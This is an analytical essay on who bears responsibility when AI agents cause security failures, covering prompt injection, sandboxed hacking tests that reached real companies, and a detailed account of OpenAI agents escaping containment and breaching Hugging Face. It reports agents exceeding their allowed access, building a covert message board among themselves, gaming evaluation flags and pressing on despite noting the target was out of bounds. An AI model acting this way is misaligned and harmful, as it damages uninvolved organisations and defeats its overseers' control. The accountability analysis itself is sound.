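Builders know that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so they have much less room to blame a model's developer when this causes a security failure. They have to design for it, as engineers do with any part that sometimes fails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be completely fixed, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful prompt injection can do.

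The builder also has control that the other parties lack. It decides which sources the harness copies into the model's input, which tools the model can call, which calls need approval and where the output goes. It can enforce these decisions in ordinary code, for example by leaving out a "send" function so that the harness cannot send anything. A deployer can narrow or widen some of this, but only within the options the builder offers. The developer rarely knows which product will use its model, and the user often sees little more than a text box.

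### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is decades older than language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. That user wasn't allowed to change the file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing data.

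An assistant that reads an employee's email is in much the same position. It has the employee's permissions, so a stranger without them can get it to fetch a file by sending an email.

The usual fix for the older problem is to check the requester's permissions instead of the program's. This works for a compiler because it can track which file name came from the user. A model receives the employee's question and the stranger's email as one text, and the harness receives only the resulting tool call, so it cannot reliably determine which sentence prompted it. The National Cyber Security Centre also draws this contrast, and argues that language models are inherently confusable in a way that older deputies were not.

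Once a stranger's text has entered the model's input, a careful builder has to make the harness treat every later tool call as one the stranger might have requested, and allow only calls that would be safe even if the stranger had. This rule is crude and makes the product less useful, but the builder can apply it without understanding how the model works internally.

### Taking away one ingredient

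The "lethal trifecta" is a form of the confused deputy problem in which a system has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text and can send data out, so an attacker can trick it into leaking the private data. A system with only two of the three is much safer. An assistant that reads private files and strangers' mail but can't send anything may give the employee a wrong answer, but it can't send a secret to the stranger. If it reads the web and posts messages but has no private data, it has no secret to leak. If it handles private files and sends messages but reads only text from trusted colleagues, an outsider has no way to instruct it.

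A builder can therefore break the combination at whichever point harms the product least. A separate agent with no access to the mailbox can do web research. The harness can strip links and images from answers and block connections to outside addresses, though outbound channels are easy to miss. In EchoLeak, for example, an approved Microsoft service relayed the data. Excluding outside mail is the most thorough option and often the least acceptable, since the customer may have bought the assistant to read that mail.

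A more elaborate design keeps all three ingredients but stops the stranger's text from choosing the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. Suppose a user asks it to send Bob the total from the latest invoice. One model, which sees only that request, writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the total and send it to Bob. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. A malicious invoice can still supply a false total, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

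The design struggles when the user's request is "do whatever this email asks", because the steps then have to come from the untrusted text. CaMeL also completed fewer tasks than an undefended system, 77% against 84% on a standard set of agent tasks. How much those seven points matter depends on what the product does, but a builder handling medical records would need a good reason to reject the design over so small a loss.

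The trifecta is about leaks, but an injection can do damage without sending anything out if the agent reads a stranger's text and has a "delete" tool. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, widens the third ingredient to include any change to data or systems as well as outside communication, and advises against giving an agent all three without human supervision. This rule is also aimed at attackers, but nobody planted an instruction in the Kiro outage or the Medicare intrusion. The builder's relevant choices in those cases were simpler, such as how narrow to make the permissions and whether to connect the agent to the live internet.

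### Dividing the duties

Cloud computing companies faced a similar argument over blame and responded with the shared-responsibility model, a published list of who secures what. The provider secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The provider takes on more as the service becomes more complete. For example, a customer that rents a bare server has to update the operating system, while one that rents a finished email service doesn't.

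Microsoft's version for AI has three layers. The platform layer covers the model, its training data and the machines that run it. The application layer covers the product around the model, including its data connections, plugins and safety checks. The usage layer covers how people use the product, including staff training, access rights and acceptable-use rules. A Copilot customer is responsible for only the usage layer, while a customer that builds its own assistant is also responsible for much of the application layer.

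Prompt injection involves all of these layers. The model wrongly treats text as instructions, which is a platform failure, but the leak also depends on a data connection in the application and on a file that too many employees could open, which is a usage failure. A cloud provider can promise that a disk encrypts its contents, and the customer can rely on that, but a model's developer can at best promise that the model resists most injections. The application's builder therefore has to protect against failures in the developer's layer.

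A list of duties also doesn't settle who checks that the other party has done its part. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, saw a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notice, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Several security tests that went wrong that year were closely tied to this gap.

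### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests new models' hacking skills for the large AI companies. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The environment should have had no connection to the internet, but it did. (OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was a separate matter, in which the models escaped from a closed environment.)

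Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorized access at three organisations. In four runs, the made-up target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

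Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its contractor, Irregular, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat what it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the logs, and that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

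Meta's spokesperson was blunter, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had inadvertently given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta said it was still investigating and promised a full retrospective. OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, also refers to a misconfigured environment and a made-up name that matched a real domain.

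Google's three incidents dated from May, and Irregular told Google about them in late July. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password at a real company that shared its name with the test's made-up target, and in other runs it found two more companies' credentials in public code repositories and used them. Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays the Journal's reporting, Google said that Gemini had stopped each time once it recognised a real company, and that "the model acted appropriately". Google had seen no need to disclose the incidents publicly because there had been no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay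 outsiders to find their weaknesses, but the comparison is poor because these three companies had not invited anyone to test them.

Irregular accepted much of this. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company left internet access on unintentionally and missed the matching domain through "human oversight". But it adds that the instructions gave the models the target's internal addresses, and that a few models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic says the prompt set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, because telling a model where the target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. Irregular plans changes that include a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers, which suggests that nobody had written down who should confirm that the environment was closed.

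Irregular also maintained that all the disclosures concerned one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that Irregular had given three explanations for the name clash: an oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the kind of overlap that occurs when someone later registers a new domain. Only the last would excuse the original check. Irregular said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing, but Google had still said nothing.

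The incidents partly support the builder view, because models from four competing developers went through the same open connection, and closing it would have prevented all of these break-ins. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, which required no change to any model. However, it is hard to say who the builder was. Irregular made the environment, but Anthropic wrote a prompt for it and chose to run its models without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour.

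The connection doesn't fully explain the incidents, though. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so nearly all runs with the same kind of set-up stayed inside. Among those that got out, Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped. The environment determined whether a model could reach a real company, and the model strongly affected what happened next. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but it also accepts that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior" and plans more training.

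Each company's account also suits its interests. A developer selling a model benefits when the test is blamed instead of the model, and Irregular, whose customers are the developers, wrote that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic may have reconsidered how strongly to argue this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later backed away from the letter.

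### When the parts come from someone else

Builders can object that they don't fully control what they build with. A model's developer may update it while thousands of applications are using it, and a product that was safe before the update may behave differently afterward. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a set of programming questions, the share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks. The code itself was not necessarily worse, but an application that ran the answers directly would have stopped working even if its builder had changed nothing. A safety check tuned to one version's behavior could fail the same way.

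Model developers often let builders stay on a fixed, dated version of a model, so a builder who chose automatic updates for a sensitive product has a weak complaint if an update causes a failure. The complaint is stronger when the developer retires the old version and leaves little time to test the new one. Even then, it applies mostly to builders who relied on the model itself for security, because a harness that blocks email to outside addresses still blocks it after the model changes.

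Unsafe defaults are a harder problem, because the builder may have copied them along with code that everyone uses. One example is a 2026 dispute over the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In its local mode, the application starts a tool by running a command on its own computer, usually one from a settings file. The security firm OX Security objected in April that Anthropic's software kits would run whatever command they received. If a builder's product lets a stranger influence that command, perhaps through a web form or an injected instruction to edit the file, the stranger can run any program on the machine. Anthropic reportedly called the behaviour expected and left it to builders to check what goes into the command.

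Anthropic has a reasonable case. The local mode is meant to start programs, and nobody writing a general-purpose kit can know which programs a particular builder means to start. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and few people blame the language when a website passes a visitor's text to that function. On this argument, the builder made the mistake by connecting a powerful function to an untrusted source, which created another confused deputy.

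OX Security's side of the argument draws support from its report of the same weakness in several products by different builders. When many builders make the same mistake with the same kit, the kit is probably part of the reason. Anthropic could have made the kits refuse unfamiliar commands unless the builder explicitly allowed them. Builders with unusual needs would have had to write an extra line of code, but those who had never thought about the danger would have had some protection. The same reasoning favours making a developer correct a flaw that a thousand applications inherit.

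A builder who lets strangers fill in a command still seems to bear most of the blame, because the danger has long been well known. Anthropic's share depends on how clearly it had warned builders and how much a safer default would have broken. That share probably grew once it had the report, because it then knew that builders were making this mistake.

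## The view that the whole system's design failed, and the Hugging Face intrusion

The people who write a permissive software kit and the people who connect it to a web form may never speak to each other, and each group may think its own part is safe. Safety engineers have long seen this pattern in aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals. After an accident, many of them now ask which controls should have prevented it, why those controls failed together, and who was in charge of each, instead of looking for one faulty part.

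### Accidents as failures of control

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes people make at the time of the accident. Others are latent conditions, such as a poor design or a missing procedure, that can go unnoticed for years. Investigators can easily find the person who made the last mistake, but the people who created the latent conditions often had more chances to prevent the accident.

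Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that a search for failures still misses accidents in which every part works as specified. Her 2004 model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a committee, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. If the feedback is late or missing, the controller has inaccurate information about the process and may give a dangerous command or fail to give a necessary one. Controllers also supervise other controllers, as managers supervise engineers who supervise a machine.

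An analyst using STAMP starts with a constraint, such as that test agents must not reach the internet. The analyst then works out who had to enforce it at each level, what they could do, and what they knew at the time.

Finding who had to enforce a constraint is harder when hundreds of people share the work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had used the phrase "the problem of many hands" about government, and in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems. We usually blame someone who both caused a harm and was at fault. In a large software project, there may be no such person. The engineer whose code caused the harm may have worked carefully, while the manager who cut the testing budget never touched the code. Nissenbaum worried that everyone could then truthfully point to somebody else, and that victims would have nobody to hold to account.

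OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this view, because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of what its staff saw and decided in the weeks before it.

### Two months of warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. As in Irregular's exercises, success produces a hidden "flag". OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, closed environments without a direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. Each sandbox was therefore connected to a program with internet access.

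The trouble began in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it could not open. The agent kept trying to reach the links, including through Artifactory, and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and wrote a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, which created an improvised message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential.

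By May 26, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about this.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

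It continued until the agents' heavy use of Artifactory took the service down late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the weak points they knew of, and reported a flaw to JFrog. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

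### The intrusion

Early on July 8, within a day of the restart, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. That evening they set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on it by July 13, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) About 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

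On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents ran commands on the company's servers by using the credentials and exploiting weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines that work together. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

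No one at OpenAI had detected the attack when most of it ended. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### How two companies found that they had the same case

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but for a week it could not identify the intruder. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not identify the model behind it. The company said it did not know which model was used and suggested two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or a freely downloadable one. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach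 had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alert went off at OpenAI about a different attack. Agents running on another internal model had found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to get into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it prompted staff to investigate. They found an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where agents had been keeping tools and stolen data. The files included Hugging Face credentials.

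On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised that the two cases were one. OpenAI says two credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two companies' disclosures as accounts of the same intrusion from opposite ends.

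The matching credentials are fairly weak evidence on their own, because the agents started with credentials anyone could have found online. A private storage account that appears in both companies' records is stronger evidence, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the name of OpenAI's server to turn up in the victim's investigation. Together, the three leave little doubt about which company's agents carried out the intrusion, but they do not show why the agents did it or whose mistake allowed it.

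The identification also depended on luck. If the second group of agents had not attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI might have continued to assume that the incident Hugging Face announced had nothing to do with OpenAI.

### What each layer contributed

Some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Impossibility may not be the only reason agents went to the board, because they also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that more agents took part when it allowed more reasoning. But OpenAI chose the long reasoning budgets as well as the tasks, and it had trained the research model to be persistent.

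Training had also rewarded out-of-bounds probing. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but its tools could not set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time stamp, and earned a positive reward. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that had contributed to the research model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

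The message board and the training then affected each other. The research model was trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model in July. A hole in the infrastructure thus helped shape the model that got through the rebuilt infrastructure. Reason's slices describe this poorly because their holes arise independently, and Leveson's loops of control and feedback fit it better.

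The shared credential gave all these agents a common place to communicate. Removing it in July did not prevent a second board, but using separate credentials in May might have prevented the first board and some of what the model learned as a result. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell afterwards which workload did what.

JFrog's software had flaws that nobody knew about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight in one version's release notes that JFrog credited OpenAI staff with reporting. OpenAI could hardly have fixed a flaw before anyone had found it. It could have assumed that some existed, especially since it was testing models on their ability to find flaws, but it let the sandbox depend heavily on this one program. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network isolation.

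OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards because a test with them on would underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's own later tests suggest that the software around its commercial products makes such behaviour much rarer. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but containment then depends entirely on the sandbox. Monitoring also becomes more important, and OpenAI's automated checks of chains of thought mostly covered internal coding, not research runs like these. The company says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, assessing its own fix against an incident it already understood.

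Hugging Face's defences had weaknesses too. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions one shared credential with full administrator rights over a cluster. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still reached one object that contained 136 keys. The attack also took place largely over a weekend, and the company lists among its repairs a change that alerts a responder to a severe signal within minutes on any day of the week. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that staff had to piece together thousands of faint signals while the agents kept trying new routes, and that the successful route was hidden among the failures.

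### Three accounts of the same attack

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events but differ on the intrusion's purpose. Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did to its servers, concluded that the purpose was to steal the test answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which describes the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation.

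Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' chains of thought, found that within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, so most of them no longer needed answers. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and came to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked, in an attack that involved hundreds of agents. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks.

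The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, while 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of other agents' runs. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. Hugging Face's explanation therefore seems more incomplete than wrong. However, an AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. It is also uncertain whether an agent's written reasoning is a reliable guide to why it acts.

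The accounts also differ on whether the agents "knew" that they were breaking the rules. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' chains of thought suggest that many did know. The instructions limited each agent to the intended weakness, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in and at least one refused.

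None of this establishes why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June and restarted the tests in July, which is the most important question for the systems view. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the only account of those decisions is OpenAI's own. Its admissions are probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent a missed alert, but OpenAI also chose what to emphasise. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and lists impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Unexpected" is hard to accept, because blocked tasks had already led agents to leave each other messages in May, OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, and its responders knew about a message board by June 27.

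### The "rogue" agent

Each of these layers belonged to different people, which is the situation Nissenbaum worried about. An obvious objection to the systems view is that it gives all of them an excuse. If the tasks, the training, the credential, JFrog's code and the on-call decision all contributed, each person can say that their own part would have been harmless without the others.

Saying that an agent "went rogue" can have the same effect. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the terms "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. This could affect the inquiries they list by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a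 coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a good example of the language they criticise in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which states that "No human directed the attack". That is true, since nobody told the agents to access Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI gave the agents their tasks and budgets, turned off the safeguards, and decided after an alert to let the run continue.

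Nguyen and colleagues go a little too far if they mean that these words are false. The agents had clear instructions and broke them, so "misaligned" is a fair description. But describing the agents this way doesn't settle what the company is responsible for. An employer may call an employee who ignores instructions rogue and still have to explain why one password gave access to so much.

The better reply to the objection is to divide "the system" into duties and identify who could have performed each one, and when. OpenAI does not name the teams involved, so the second column below is partly inferred from the kind of work.

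| Duty | Who could have performed it | Chance to act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep impossible tasks out of long runs, or reward an agent for stopping | OpenAI's training and evaluation teams | From May 8, when the first blocked task led to probing |
| Give each workload its own credential | OpenAI's infrastructure team | Any time before July 5 |
| Keep the sandbox closed even if one program fails | OpenAI's infrastructure and security teams | By May 26, when agents first got out through Artifactory |
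| Stop a run that leaves its bounds | OpenAI's on-call staff, under a rule from their managers | June 27 |
| Restart only after finding out what the agents had done | OpenAI's incident leaders | July 5 to 7 |
| Limit what one credential opens, and answer severe alerts at weekends | Hugging Face | Before July 11 |

The duties carry different weight. Hugging Face's failures helped the agents get further, but its duty to secure its systems was to the customers whose data it held, not to OpenAI's agents. JFrog is not in the table because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it knew of the flaws before OpenAI reported them. It would belong there if it had known and said nothing.

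The June 27 decision looks like the worst mistake, but much of the responsibility for it belongs to whoever should have written rules on which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who can stop a run. OpenAI has only since begun to write them. The staff on call were watching a test of hacking ability, so an alert about apparent hacking was not much of a surprise. It would be easy to blame them alone, which would make them one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

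The decision to restart testing is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of a company service during a test. Its responders fixed the weak points and ran the same kind of test again two days later, while the leaders still did not know that the agents had been communicating with each other. In Leveson's terms, the people who had the power to stop the test had a wrong picture of the process, although two groups of their colleagues had seen the agents communicating. The fault lay mainly in the feedback to leaders, and it was somebody's job to make sure that such a finding reached them.

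Leveson herself discourages using accident analysis to assign blame, because people who fear blame hide what they know. The table above has this drawback, since an engineer at the next company may hesitate to write down that a team saw the message board in May. One way to limit the harm is to hold the company responsible for the duties while protecting employees who report that it neglected them.

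Named duties also let outsiders check whether the repairs work. Under a procedure OpenAI published in August, the teams on call should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In September its agents escaped again, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, and the company suspended its most advanced training for 11 days, until October 1. Later that month it adopted the position that developers should train frontier models without internet access. Anthropic doubts that anyone can imitate complex web research faithfully offline, and expects that isolating the training infrastructure would be difficult and expensive. If OpenAI is right, keeping the sandbox closed was the most important duty all along. Even if it is wrong, the September escape suggests that better alerts were not enough.

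### How the other three views read the same record

Someone who blames the user or the deployer will point out that OpenAI gave the agents their tasks, ran the agents on its own machines and kept the results. No customer was involved, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

Someone who blames the developer would point mainly to the rewarded probing. The same sandbox might have contained a model that gave up when a task was impossible, and at least one agent did refuse to join the attack. The attackers were mostly instances of the research model, which also seems to support this view, but the evidence is weak because Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

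Someone who blames the builder will reply that a sandbox is meant to contain models that misbehave. OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability with the safeguards off, but still gave thousands of agents one credential and a program that could reach the internet.

Each of these readings is largely correct, and all of them hold OpenAI responsible, as they did in the Medicare case. The systems view adds two things they tend to miss. It explains how the message board and the training made each other worse, which nobody would find by examining the model or the sandbox separately. It also covers the decisions of June 27 and July 7, which were about whether to carry on rather than about the model or the software.

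The views would disagree about who was responsible if different companies had held the roles. Suppose a bank had bought the model from one company and the sandbox from another, and its own staff had dismissed the alert. The model's developer could blame the sandbox, the sandbox's builder could blame the model, and both could blame the bank. A list of duties would still show what each had left undone, but dividing the loss would require estimating how much each omission had contributed. OpenAI could look for evidence of this in its own records of the agents, the network and the training runs, whereas the bank, the developer and the builder would each hold only some of those records.

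## Finding the cause in the record of a failed run

If the bank, the developer and the builder pooled their records, an investigator could see what each part did and in what order, but would still have to work out which events caused the loss. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about what makes an event a cause. Since 2025, computer scientists have measured how often people and language models can find the step that caused the failure in the record of an AI agent's failed run.

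### Two ways the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when only one thing went wrong, but helps much less when several things had to go wrong together. In EchoLeak, the classifier, the model, the link filter and the list of approved sites all had to fail, so each failure is a but-for cause and the test gives no reason to pick one.

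Redundancy creates the opposite problem. Suppose two agents at a company, A and B, both read a malicious email that tells them to send the customer list to a stranger. A sends it. B is about to do the same, but stops when it sees that the list has already been sent. Without A, B would have sent the list, so A is not a but-for cause of the leak. B is not one either, because it sent nothing and the leak would have happened without it.

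Someone could deliberately spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) call this "attribution laundering" in *HANSARD*. The same effect can also arise without planning. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which would probably have gone ahead without any single one of them.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

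The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause that works even when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. The investigator removes the suspected cause while holding some other facts fixed. If the harm then disappears, what was removed counts as a cause. In a version Halpern published in 2015, the investigator may hold those facts only at their actual values.

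In the example, B never acted, so it is not a cause. If we remove A's message and still assume B did not send the list, the list never leaves the company, so A is a cause.

Now suppose that A and B both send the list at the same moment. With B's real behaviour held fixed, B still sends the list, so removing A's action alone changes nothing. Under the 2015 version, neither agent is a cause by itself, although the two together are. An earlier version also let the investigator imagine other facts being different, and in 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern used this to grade responsibility. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before that agent's action becomes decisive. A's action becomes decisive if we suppose that B did not send the list, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's is also 1/2.

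A court could not sensibly use these degrees to divide damages, because they don't have to add up to one. Each of the four EchoLeak failures was already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1, for a total of 4. A company could also make each degree as small as it liked by running more copies of an agent. If ten agents had all sent the customer list, each would have a degree of 1/10.

The definition is also hard to apply in practice because it requires a causal model, meaning a description of which events depend on which others, and after an incident usually nobody has one. Sardianos and colleagues also cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

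### When the combination did the harm

Sardianos and colleagues propose a number, the synergy residual, that is meant to show when a group of agents caused harm that no single member could have prevented. Let v(S) be the probability that removing a set of agents S would have averted the harm, with the remaining agents free to react. The residual is

ρ = [v(all agents) − the sum of v(each agent alone)] ÷ v(all agents)

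In the backup case, removing both agents is certain to prevent the leak, so v(all) is 1. Removing only A doesn't prevent it because B steps in, and removing only B doesn't because A has already acted. The residual is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, its highest possible value, which means that the harm came from having both agents there and that removing just one would not have helped.

When four parts fail in series, as in EchoLeak, fixing any one of them prevents the leak. Each v is therefore 1, they add up to 4, and the residual is (1 − 4)/1, or −3. A negative residual means that there were several separate chances to stop the harm, any one of which would have been enough.

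HANSARD also divides the harm among the agents by Shapley value, a method from game theory whose shares always add up to the whole. For each agent, the method averages the effect of removing it over every order in which the agents could be removed. The table compares the three measures.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Synergy residual | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sent the list, B was ready to | A 1, B 0 | 1 | 1/2 each |
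| A and B both sent it | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Four failures in series | 1 each | −3 | 1/4 each |
| A sent it, B would never have | A 1, B 0 | 0 | A 1, B 0 |

The residual and the Shapley shares are the same whether B sent the list or was only ready to send it as a backup. Half the blame seems harsh for an agent that did nothing, though it may be fair to whoever deployed two agents that would both obey a stranger. In the backup case, HANSARD would separately identify A as the cause by using the 2015 definition. When both agents sent the list, that search finds no single cause, and an investigator needs the high residual to avoid concluding that nobody was responsible.

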